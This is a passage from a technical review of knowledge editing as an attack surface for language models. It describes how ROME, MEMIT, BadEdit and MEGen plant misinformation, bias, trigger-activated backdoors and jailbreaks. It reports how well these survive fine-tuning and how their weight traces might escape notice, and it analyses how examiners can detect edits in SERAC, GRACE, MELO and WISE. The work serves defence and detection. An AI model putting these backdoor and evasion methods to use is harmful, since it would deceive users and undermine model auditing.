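Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured how reliably such edits work. They inserted false statements one at a time into five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some statements concerned everyday matters ("Vaccines contain microchips") and others used specialist terms ("Osteoblasts impede myelination"). The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer after a ROME edit, first to a direct question and then to one that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations":

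| Model | Everyday, direct | Everyday, other name | Specialist, direct | Specialist, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 90% | 72% | 52% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 85% | 55% | 83% | 17% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 73% | 53% | 58% | 13% |
| Alpaca | 45% | 23% | 53% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 49% | 80% | 13% |

Before editing, the models gave the planted answer to at most 5% of the direct questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday misinformation is easier to plant than specialist misinformation. With ROME, their results clearly support this only for questions that use another name. On direct questions, Alpaca and Vicuna gave the planted answer more often when the misinformation was specialist.

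They also inserted single stereotyped sentences, such as one linking women to poor performance in maths. In Llama 3, ROME raised the share of matching answers from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. The published percentages are consistent with 25 examples for gender and 27 for race, so these tests were small.

Inserting one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 by editing also raised its bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation. The edit may have made the model more biased in general, or it may only have made the model less willing to answer "unknown". Either change would raise the score in every category, because the score counts every definite answer as biased and only answers like "unknown" as unbiased. Inserting a harmless sentence of the same form would help to separate the two explanations.

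Single edits hardly affected ordinary benchmarks. Llama 3's accuracy on BoolQ's reading questions fell from 62.4% to 61.1% after a misinformation edit and to 59.9% after an honest correction. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that users will struggle to tell a malicious edit from a benign one, or from no edit at all. This evidence applies to users who have only benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues didn't examine the weights, where each ROME edit leaves a rank-one change. They also didn't fine-tune the edited models, and benign edits vary widely in how well they survive fine-tuning.

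### Backdoors

A backdoor differs from a fact about one subject because the attacker wants its trigger, such as a meaningless string of letters, to work in any text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to treat planting a backdoor as a knowledge editing problem, in *BadEdit*. They changed three adjacent MLP output matrices in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using 15 example texts with the trigger and up to 15 of the same texts without it. One backdoor made the model call every film review negative, and another made it give Hungarian as everyone's mother tongue. In GPT-J, the trigger worked in 97% to 100% of cases across four tasks, and performance without the trigger stayed within about one percentage point of the original on most tests.

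Fine-tuning all of GPT-J on 67,349 texts produced a backdoor that worked as often as BadEdit's but harmed the model much more. The share of exact answers on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, fell from 55.6% to 40.2% after fine-tuning, and to 55.5% after BadEdit.

BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived later training. After full fine-tuning on clean data, the film-review trigger still worked in 89% of cases in GPT-J and 100% in GPT2-XL, probably because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't directly penalize the response to it. Rewording the task weakened the backdoors more than fine-tuning did. When the possible answers included "Bad" instead of "Negative", the backdoor's success rate in GPT-J fell to 58%.

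*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used MEMIT's update formula to plant a different kind of backdoor. The edited model still does what the user asks, but the trigger makes it add dangerous content, such as text about terrorism after it classifies a film review. With 5 to 30 examples, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on most tasks in Llama 2. Without the trigger, the model produced such content at most 1.4% of the time. After further training with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, the success rate was still between 92% and 98%. The method had a more noticeable side effect in Baichuan2, whose ordinary accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.9% to 70.8%.

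### What the backdoors leave in the weights

Neither paper reports the rank of its updates, but the formulas limit it. BadEdit adds one MEMIT-style update for the triggered texts and another for the ordinary ones, so the change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30. An examiner who counted edits by rank could mistake this backdoor for as many as 30 edited facts.

MEGen should leave a much simpler trace. Its examples share the same words up to and including the trigger and differ only in what follows. Later words can't affect the key, so all N examples have the same key k. If r̄ is the average of their residuals, MEMIT's formula reduces to

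ΔW = N r̄ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + N kᵀC⁻¹k)

This update has rank one for any number of examples N, and it approaches ROME's update as N grows. In the earlier 2×2 case, where kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25, one example moves the output 56% of the way to its target and thirty examples move it 97% of the way. The backdoor would therefore look like a single edited fact, repeated in each edited layer.

| Attack | Matrices changed | Rank in each | Examples | Success | Success after later training |
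|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False moon landing in GPT-J (Huynh and Hardouin) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Demonstration only | Not tested |
| Misinformation in Llama 3 (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52–90% | Not tested |
| Biased sentences in Llama 3 (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 92–100% | Not tested |
| BadEdit in GPT-J (Li and colleagues) | 3 | At most 30 | 15, plus ordinary versions | 97–100% | 84–100% |
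| MEGen in Llama 2 (Qiu and colleagues) | One per edited layer | 1, by the formula | 5–30 | 63–100% | 92–98% |

The success rates are for direct questions or instructions, without worked examples in the prompt. The papers don't seem to report the norms of the updates, so it's unclear how detectable these backdoors would be without the base model for comparison.

### Searching for a trigger instead of a subject

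KSTER can also recover the span of the keys from a BadEdit update. But these keys belong to the trigger and to ordinary texts, so a list of people, places and companies would probably not contain the right candidate.

For a one-word trigger, the examiner could try every word in a large dictionary, since KSTER has worked with ten million candidates. But KSTER relies on a subject's key staying nearly the same from sentence to sentence, and Li and colleagues needed several keys for one trigger because its representation varies greatly with the surrounding text. The span of fifteen of these keys should include whatever they have in common, so the trigger would probably score higher than most words, though not as close to 1 as an edited subject does.

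MEGen's triggers would be harder to list because the method edits the trigger together with the preceding word or words, and 50,000 words make 2.5 billion possible pairs. An examiner could rank single words first and then extend only the highest-ranked ones, though nobody appears to have tried this.

Some backdoors have no trigger word. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks in which the trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats concepts as a natural next step from fixed words, because language models can encode many concepts. Concept-ROT uses model editing to plant a backdoor that a subject area, such as computer science, can activate. To look for a concept backdoor, an examiner would need candidate topics instead of names, and could represent each topic by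 the average key over many texts about it.

### Jailbreaks and newer attacks

A knowledge edit can weaken the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Hazra and colleagues used ROME to insert one unethical response. The edited models then gave more unethical responses, including on topics unrelated to the edit.

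Other attacks make the jailbreak depend on a trigger, so the model still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. *DualEdit* (2025) does this by editing a small set of weights. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) targets an internal feature linked to refusal, not the model's output words. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests won't reveal such a backdoor unless the test prompts include the trigger.

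Attacks on mixture-of-experts models may leave an additional trace in the router. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in models that act as agents, describes an earlier attack called BadMoE that hides its backdoor in rarely used experts and changes the router to send triggered text there. The knowledge editors MoEEdit and MoTE do not change the router, so changes to both the experts and the router would be evidence against an ordinary factual edit.

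In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model is given a checkpoint, a description of the wanted backdoor and a few labelled reviews, and has to produce the altered weights. Because it can choose its own method, an examiner can't count on finding the low-rank pattern that a closed-form editor leaves. The paper measures side effects separately for positive and negative reviews. An edit that makes the edited model call more reviews negative, with or without the trigger, lowers accuracy on positive reviews but can raise it on negative ones, so overall accuracy may hide the change.

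### Harm in the EditRisk-Bench tests

Mao and colleagues combined 6,863 cases of misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour in EditRisk-Bench, the May 2026 benchmark. Their most detailed results are for misinformation. The next table shows how often the edited model gave the planted answer, how often the edit carried over to related questions, and how often answers that should have stayed the same did so:

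| Model and editor | Planted answer | Related questions | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ROME | 99% | 58% | 42% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 72% | 39% | 37% |
| Mistral, ROME | 87% | 54% | 50% |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 90% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, ROME | 99% | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99% | 56% | 42% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are hard to notice because they hardly change a model's general abilities. After five misinformation edits with ROME, Llama 3's BoolQ score fell by only about one percentage point. But the last column of the table shows that at least half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed, probably because many of these questions concern other facts about the edited subject, which share its key. An examiner who suspects that a particular subject was edited could therefore ask many questions about it and look for unexpected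 errors.

Their benchmark scores for bias edits also match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

Models rarely used planted facts in multi-step reasoning. In one test, Llama 3 repeated every planted fact after ROME edits, but its accuracy on questions that combined those facts with others rose only from 16% to 21%. For edits that reflected real changes in the world, accuracy reached 46%. Mao and colleagues suggest that models absorb plausible updates more easily. But the questions about real changes were also simpler, as 76% of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about invented changes.

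The benchmark also tests GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which usually gave the planted answers. These tests put the false statements in the prompt, so they don't measure how well either model would resist a change to its weights.

### Which detectors have faced malicious edits

Most detectors for ROME and MEMIT edits have only been tested on ordinary facts with the answers swapped:

| Method | Test material |
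|---|---|
| KSTER | CounterFact and zsRE facts |
| EditScope and bottom-rank approximation (Youssef and colleagues) | CounterFact and YAGO facts |
| DEED classifiers | CounterFact and zsRE facts |
| KETI classifiers of edit types (Li and colleagues, a different group from BadEdit's) | Misinformation, bias, offensive text and harmful advice, but not with ROME or MEMIT |
| Singular-vector searches by Zhong and Raghunathan and by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Backdoors planted by fine-tuning |

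A planted falsehood such as the one about the moon landing has the same form as a CounterFact edit, so the results should carry over fairly well. They may not carry over to backdoors. DEED examines how a model responds to a given prompt, so it can miss a backdoor when the prompt lacks the trigger. Methods that examine the weights avoid this problem, but EditScope was trained on edits to single facts, whereas a backdoor like BadEdit's links many keys to one behaviour.

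Li and colleagues argue that a common defence, searching the training data for poisoned examples, doesn't apply to BadEdit because the attacker never poisons a public dataset. They didn't test whether searching the weights would work. An examiner who could compare the edited model with the base model would easily find the changes, which have rank 30 or less and are in three adjacent matrices.

### How serious is the risk?

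Youssef and colleagues argue in a 2025 ICML position paper that knowledge editing poses serious safety risks that people have largely overlooked. Free software makes editing easy, and most methods need only one example per fact. MEMIT can insert ten facts into a seven-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. Public model hubs don't check publishers' claims about how they trained a model, so an attacker could release one that is better at summarising news but contains a planted political falsehood. Users who noticed the error would probably mistake it for an ordinary AI error.

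The harm can also spread beyond the people who use the edited model. The paper describes simulations by Ju and colleagues in which edited models passed false facts to unedited ones in conversation. The falsehoods lasted longer when the unedited models could look up old chats.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) partly supports this. It found that even a few dozen edits can make a model less safe and that current editors are impractical for production use. Youssef and colleagues reply that researchers have already fixed some of these problems, such as the collapses caused by the original ROME code. An attacker also needs those fixes less than an honest developer does, since one edit was enough for PoisonGPT.

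Malicious edits could still reach many people, even though most use proprietary services, whose owners control the weights. Journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer to run open models themselves, and their writing reaches many other people. An employee could also edit a proprietary model from inside the company. These routes to harm are plausible, but all the malicious uses the paper reviews come from research, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

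The third objection is that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues answer that many tests look for systematic patterns, which a targeted edit may not produce. This answer is convincing for a single false fact but less so for bias. Chen and colleagues report that editing in one biased sentence makes a model more biased in general, and if that is right, an ordinary bias test might detect the change.

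Youssef and colleagues want model hubs to verify how publishers made their models. They also want researchers to develop models that stop working properly if edited without a private key, and they suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. An attacker could earn the badge by declaring the harmless edits and omitting the planted one, unless somebody with the base model checked the list against the weight difference ΔW.

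## Editors that leave the base weights untouched

Some editors leave every original weight unchanged and store the edit in a list of texts, a table of activations, a switched adapter, a second copy of a matrix, or the prompt. An examiner who subtracts the base model's weights from the original weights in such a model gets zero everywhere. But the model still needs a stored edit and a mechanism for triggering it, and an examiner with all the files can often read both. That examiner usually has the base model too, because the release contains it.

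### SERAC: a list of edits and a second model

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which adds three parts to a model: a cache of edits written as text, a scope classifier and a second, often smaller, language model. The classifier estimates the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each cached edit. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, the second model answers, using the prompt and the most relevant edit as input.

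An examiner with the files can read the cache directly. It stores about 3 KB per edit, and an entry such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" gives the subject, relation and new object, so the examiner doesn't have to search for them. The publisher can't leave the text out, because the second model needs it as input, but could encrypt it. This follows from the design; Mitchell and colleagues didn't study detection.

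SERAC never uses the base model's weights, activations or gradients, so someone could wrap it around a model they can reach only through another company's interface. An examiner would then have no weights to compare.

### GRACE: stored activations and replacement values

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the edits inside the network. Their editor wraps one layer and gives it a codebook. Each entry has four parts:

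- a key, which is the activation that enters the layer at the last token of the edited prompt
- a value, found by gradient descent, that makes the later layers produce the new answer
- a radius around the key
- a label, which is the new answer itself

When the model runs, GRACE finds the stored key nearest to the current activation. If the activation lies within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the value stored for that key. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

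The number of entries is only a minimum for the number of edits, because a new edit can share an existing entry that has the same answer. In a small T5 model, 1,000 edits from zsRE needed 137 entries. For corrections to GPT-generated biographies, where nearly every answer was a different sentence, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries.

To find out which prompts an entry affects, an examiner can repeat GRACE's own test:

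1. Write a candidate prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".
2. Run the model up to the wrapped layer and read the activation at the last token.
3. Measure its distance to every stored key.
4. Flag the prompt if it lies within the nearest key's radius.

Suppose a stored key is (1, 1) with a radius of 0.5. A prompt with the activation (1, 0.9) is 0.1 away and triggers the edit, while one with (0.3, 1) is 0.7 away and doesn't. A prompt outside every radius gets exactly the base model's answer. Checking 10,000 facts by their distance from stored keys therefore avoids the hundreds of false alarms that a classifier based on outputs can produce.

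Hartvigsen and colleagues ran much the same test to study how well edits generalise. During 1,000 edits to T5, they recorded which key's radius, if any, each held-out prompt fell within. They knew the edits already, though, and nobody appears to have used the method to search for unknown ones.

That search would be harder than KSTER's. KSTER looks for the key at the subject's last token, so it can test a subject without knowing the relation. GRACE's key comes from the end of the whole prompt, so the examiner has to guess the relation and the wording as well. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) tested GRACE after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1. GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited prompts but only 0.05 on reworded ones, so an examiner's own wording would usually miss too. The result depends on the model, since GRACE scored 0.94 on reworded questions in T5. Ranking candidates by distance, instead of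 accepting only those within the radius, might catch some near misses.

The labels can narrow the search. In a copy of the GRACE code posted by the Hugging Face user ZekunXi, each stored label contains the new answer's tokens, preceded by one placeholder for every token of the prompt. An examiner who finds "Rome" after nine placeholders can start with nine-token prompts about locations. The publisher could delete the labels, since GRACE needs them only to add edits. In that case, the examiner could insert a stored value into the layer during a neutral prompt and see what the model writes, but this is also untested.

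The examiner also needs to know how the editor measures distance. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses GRACE with cosine distance and an initial radius of 1.0. If that distance is one minus the cosine, the radius covers every activation less than 90 degrees from the key, so a match would be weak evidence of which prompt the edit targeted.

HoReN is a successor to GRACE that should be easier to search. It scales keys to length one and compares them by angle. Before matching, it moves the prompt's activation slightly towards nearby stored keys, which helps reworded prompts reach the right entry. In the same test on Llama 3.1, it scored 0.93 on rewordings, and its overall score stayed at or above 0.93 through 50,000 edits. An examiner who guesses the fact but not the exact wording would therefore probably find the entry. HoReN also keeps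 the old entry when a new edit contradicts it, so the codebook can preserve some of the model's editing history.

### MELO: adapters that switch on and off

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stores edits in LoRA adapters, which add a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. Each batch of edits gets its own block, made up of columns of B and the matching rows of A. MELO chooses a block by matching the prompt against a database of keys, which are grouped into clusters with radii. If the prompt lies outside the nearest cluster, MELO loads zeros and the model runs on its original weights.

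The number of batches the editor trained can be worked out from the adapter's total rank. The default for GPT2-XL is two ranks per batch, so an adapter with rank 20 holds ten batches, though each could contain one fact or a hundred. The examiner can match prompts against the database as with GRACE, then run the model with a block on and off to see both answers. Reading keys from the update, as KSTER does, would work less well here because LoRA initializes A randomly, which mixes noise into the edited keys.

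When clusters with different answers conflict, MELO can remove earlier edits from its database. It doesn't retrain the blocks for those edits, so the adapter may still contain traces of removed edits that no prompt can trigger anymore.

*LadderEdit* (2026) gives each edit its own LoRA update, then compresses the collection to save memory. If the compressed updates can still be loaded one at a time, an examiner could test each edit separately.

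### Merging an adapter into the weights

An ordinary LoRA adapter applies to every input, so a publisher can merge it into W and discard B and A. An examiner who has the base model can still subtract its weights and find the adapter's low-rank signature. Without the base model, the examiner has no separate module to read or delete and must look for the edit in a single checkpoint.

Merging a MELO adapter into the base weights also removes the switch that limits the edit to its cluster. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let the edit for the key (1, 1) add a block whose product BA has rows (0, 1) and (0, −0.5). For a subject outside the edit's cluster with the key (0, 1), the layer returns (0, 1) before merging. After merging, it returns (1, 0.5), because the edit now applies to every prompt. GRACE and WISE can't be merged faithfully either, since no single matrix can reproduce a rule that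 switches between outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a developer could also move such edits into the weights by periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole SERAC system, then emptying the cache. This would remove the readable text and probably leave a weight difference like that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### WISE: both matrices in one file

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy one MLP output matrix and edit only the copy. With W as the original and W′ as the edited copy, WISE computes a score for each prompt,

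score = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

where k is the activation entering the matrix. If the score exceeds a saved threshold, the model uses W′, and otherwise W. Training pushes the scores of edited prompts up and those of unrelated prompts down.

The router needs the difference between the two matrices, and ordinary prompts need the original. Any release that runs WISE must therefore contain enough to recover both. The examiner can compute ΔW from this one release, without obtaining the base model separately. Here is a small example, using part of the earlier ROME update:

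```
W' - W  =  | 1  1.6 |  -  | 1  0 |  =  | 0   1.6 |
           | 0  0.2 |     | 0  1 |     | 0  -0.8 |
```

The edited key (1, 1) scores 1.79, while an ordinary key such as (2, 0.1) scores 0.18. With a threshold of 1.5, only the prompt with the edited key uses the edited copy. An examiner can score candidate prompts with the same formula, then run each flagged prompt with both W and W′ to see the old and new answers.

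In tests on zsRE, Wang and colleagues found that almost all unrelated questions had routing scores below 10 and that the router sent edited and reworded prompts to the copy. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, WISE scored 0.77 on edited prompts and 0.72 on reworded ones. An examiner therefore needs the exact wording of an edit much less than with GRACE. These tests measured routing only for known edits, so the idea that the scores could help find unknown ones is an inference from the design.

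The number of WISE edits probably can't be inferred from the rank of ΔW. WISE trains groups of edits on separate copies of a weight matrix, lets each group change only a random subset of the entries, and then merges the copies. Because the subsets are random, ΔW lacks the low-rank pattern that a MEMIT update would have. With two groups, the best setting let each change 20% of the entries, so at least 64% of the merged matrix is identical to the original, which makes it easy to recognise as a version of the original.

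Later editors also keep edits in separate memories. *MEMOIR* (2025) spreads each edit sparsely over an added memory module. *MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a memory meant to carry over to new models, so an examiner might find the same memory alongside several base models.

### In-context editing: text before the question

In-context edits, the false statements and demonstrations that somebody puts before the user's question, change neither the weights nor the structure of the model.

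The examiner of a downloaded model should check the chat template, a short program usually saved with the tokenizer that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, because a publisher could put a false statement there. The examiner can format a harmless message with the template and read the result, but should also read the template's code, which could add the statement only when a message mentions a particular subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. This is an inference from how templates work, and none of the papers on in-context editing discussed here tested it.

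### What to look for in the files

| Editor | What stores the edit | What an examiner can read | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Text cache, classifier and second model | The text of each edit | Inferred from the design |
| GRACE, HoReN | Keys, values and labels at one layer | New answers, and affected prompts by matching | GRACE matching tested on known edits |
| MELO | LoRA factors and a key database | Number of batches, and affected prompts | Inferred from the design |
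| WISE | Edited copy of an MLP output matrix | ΔW, affected prompts, and old and new answers | Routing tested on known edits |
| In-context editing | Text in a template or on a server | The text, if it comes with the model | Inferred for templates |

Most of these editors also need custom code. ZekunXi's copy of GRACE replaces the chosen layer with an object that a standard loader wouldn't recognise. It registers only the values as model parameters, so PyTorch would save them in an ordinary weights file but leave out the keys, radii and labels. A working release has to store these some other way, so an examiner should look for additional files as well as unexpected tensors. A leftover tensor of values would suggest that somebody had used GRACE, even if the edits no longer worked.

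### Deleting the module

*Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves these editors out of its detection experiments because a user can undo their edits by removing the external module. This is a good argument when the user has the files and finds the module. Removing it restores the base model exactly, whereas dropping components from a ROME-edited matrix also removes trained knowledge. GRACE also allows selective reversal, since deleting one codebook entry leaves the others in place. But even if the model seems unedited after the module is removed, the base weights may contain a second edit, so the examiner should still check them.

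The argument doesn't help people who use the model through somebody else's service. Hartvigsen and colleagues present GRACE's readable codebook as a step towards tracing harmful edits, but only the operator can read the codebook or delete the module. Users may not know the module exists.

Such users can see only the outputs, though response times might occasionally help. In one test of SERAC, prompts within an edit's scope took 31 milliseconds and others took 92, because the second model was much smaller than the base model. Two other tasks showed no such gap, and network delays could easily hide one. GRACE runs its search on every prompt, so a slower response wouldn't show which prompts an edit affects.

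Classifiers that use output probabilities may be more useful, and Youssef and colleagues have already tried them on in-context edits. They may also work on other edits stored outside the weights. *SCAN* (2026) points out that editors that change hidden states add a vector to the residual stream, as weight edits do. SERAC is an exception because a different model produces the edited answer.

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to reverse in-context edits without removing the hidden text. They add special reversal tokens between that text and the question and train only the tokens' embeddings, using the loss

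L = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

Here P_o is the model's prediction for the question alone, P_r is its prediction with the edit and the reversal tokens, and P_n is its prediction with the reversal tokens but no edit. The first term trains the tokens to cancel the edit, and the second keeps them from affecting unedited questions. The tokens restored more than 80% of the original answers in several models, but between 45% and 78% in GPT2-XL.

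The hidden text comes before the user's question, so a user could in principle put reversal tokens at the start of their own message. The learned embeddings don't correspond to real words, so nobody can type them, but Youssef and colleagues also searched for ordinary vocabulary tokens with a similar effect. Training either kind requires the model's weights, so users of a closed service would have to use tokens trained on another model, which might not work. The tokens are also trained to make the model ignore whatever came before the question, so they might cancel a truthful document that the service had added, along with any falsehood.
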